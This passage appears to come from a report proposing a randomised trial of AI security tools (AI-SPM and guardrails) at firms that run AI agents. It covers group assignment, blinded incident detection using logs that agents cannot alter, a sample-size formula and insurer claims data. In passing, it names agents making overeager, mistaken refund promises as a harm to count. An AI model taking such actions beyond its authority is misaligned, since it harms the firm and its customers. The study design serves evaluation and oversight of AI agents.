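A randomised study would avoid most of these problems. An insurer could recruit firms that already run AI agents and want the tool, then randomly choose half to get it now and give it to the rest a year later. Every firm would eventually get the tool, so more firms should be willing to take part. Random assignment should make the two groups similar in staffing, budget and country, and researchers could compare them over the first year.

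The same firms could test AI-SPM and guardrails separately. A quarter would start with both, a quarter with only AI-SPM, a quarter with only guardrails and a quarter with neither. Each tool would then be in use at half the firms during the first year.

The researchers would have to find incidents the same way in both halves, without using alerts from the tool on trial. They could use insurance claims, notifications to regulators, payment records and network logs that neither the agents nor the tool can alter. They could also plant invented customers in each firm's database and watch for messages to those customers' addresses, which would reveal some leaks that nobody noticed. Investigators who don't know which firms have the tool would decide whether each event meets a definition of serious harm written before the study began. That definition should include overeager actions by the agents,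 such as mistaken refund promises, because these may never lead to insurance claims.

The analysis should keep every firm in its assigned group, even if the firm never switches the tool on. Otherwise the best-organised firms would again end up in the group with the tool. The researchers should also record how many tasks each firm gives its agents, because a firm that feels safer may give them more work.

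The number of firms needed depends on how common incidents are. If a share *p*₁ of firms would have an incident in a year without the tool and *p*₂ with it, the number needed in each group is approximately

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided significance level of 5%, meaning that a useless tool would appear to make a difference in only 5% of such studies. The 0.84 corresponds to a power of 80%, the chance of detecting the fall if it is real. For a fall from 5% to 2.5%, the formula gives

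*n* = 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.0244) / 0.025² ≈ 900

The study would therefore need about 1,800 firms, with incidents expected at about 45 firms in the group without the tool and 23 in the group with it. Less favourable assumptions quickly raise the number of firms needed.

| Assumption | Firms with an incident, without → with the tool | Firms needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| The tool halves incidents | 5% → 2.5% | about 900 |
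| A fifth of the firms given the tool never use it | 5% → 3% | about 1,500 |
| Incidents are rarer | 1% → 0.5% | about 4,700 |
| The tool prevents only a fifth of incidents | 5% → 4% | about 6,700 |
| The study counts all cyber incidents, but the tool halves only the fifth that involve AI | 5% → 4.5% | about 28,400 |

The last row is a reason to count AI incidents separately, even though investigators may sometimes disagree about which ones qualify.

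A rate of 5% may be too high. Chubb's *2026 Cyber Claims Report* (2026) gives between 0.85 and 5.39 cyber claims of all kinds per 100 policies in Europe and the UK, depending on the year and firm size. The rate also depends heavily on what counts as an incident. Resilience received 45.9 claims per 100 policies in the first half of 2026, but only 3.4% of them, or about 1.6 per 100 policies, had led to a loss.

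A study of 1,800 firms could show that incidents became rarer, but probably not that total losses fell. At the insurer Resilience, extortion makes up only 5.8% of claims but nearly three quarters of losses. With only 68 incidents in the whole study, one or two expensive ones could determine which group lost more money.

Some insurers may already have enough clients for a much larger study. At-Bay's *The 2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) draws on claims from more than 100,000 policy years (one policy year is one client insured for one year). An insurer would first need to ask each client which AI agents and protections it has. It could then offer the tools at a discount to a random half of the clients with AI agents.
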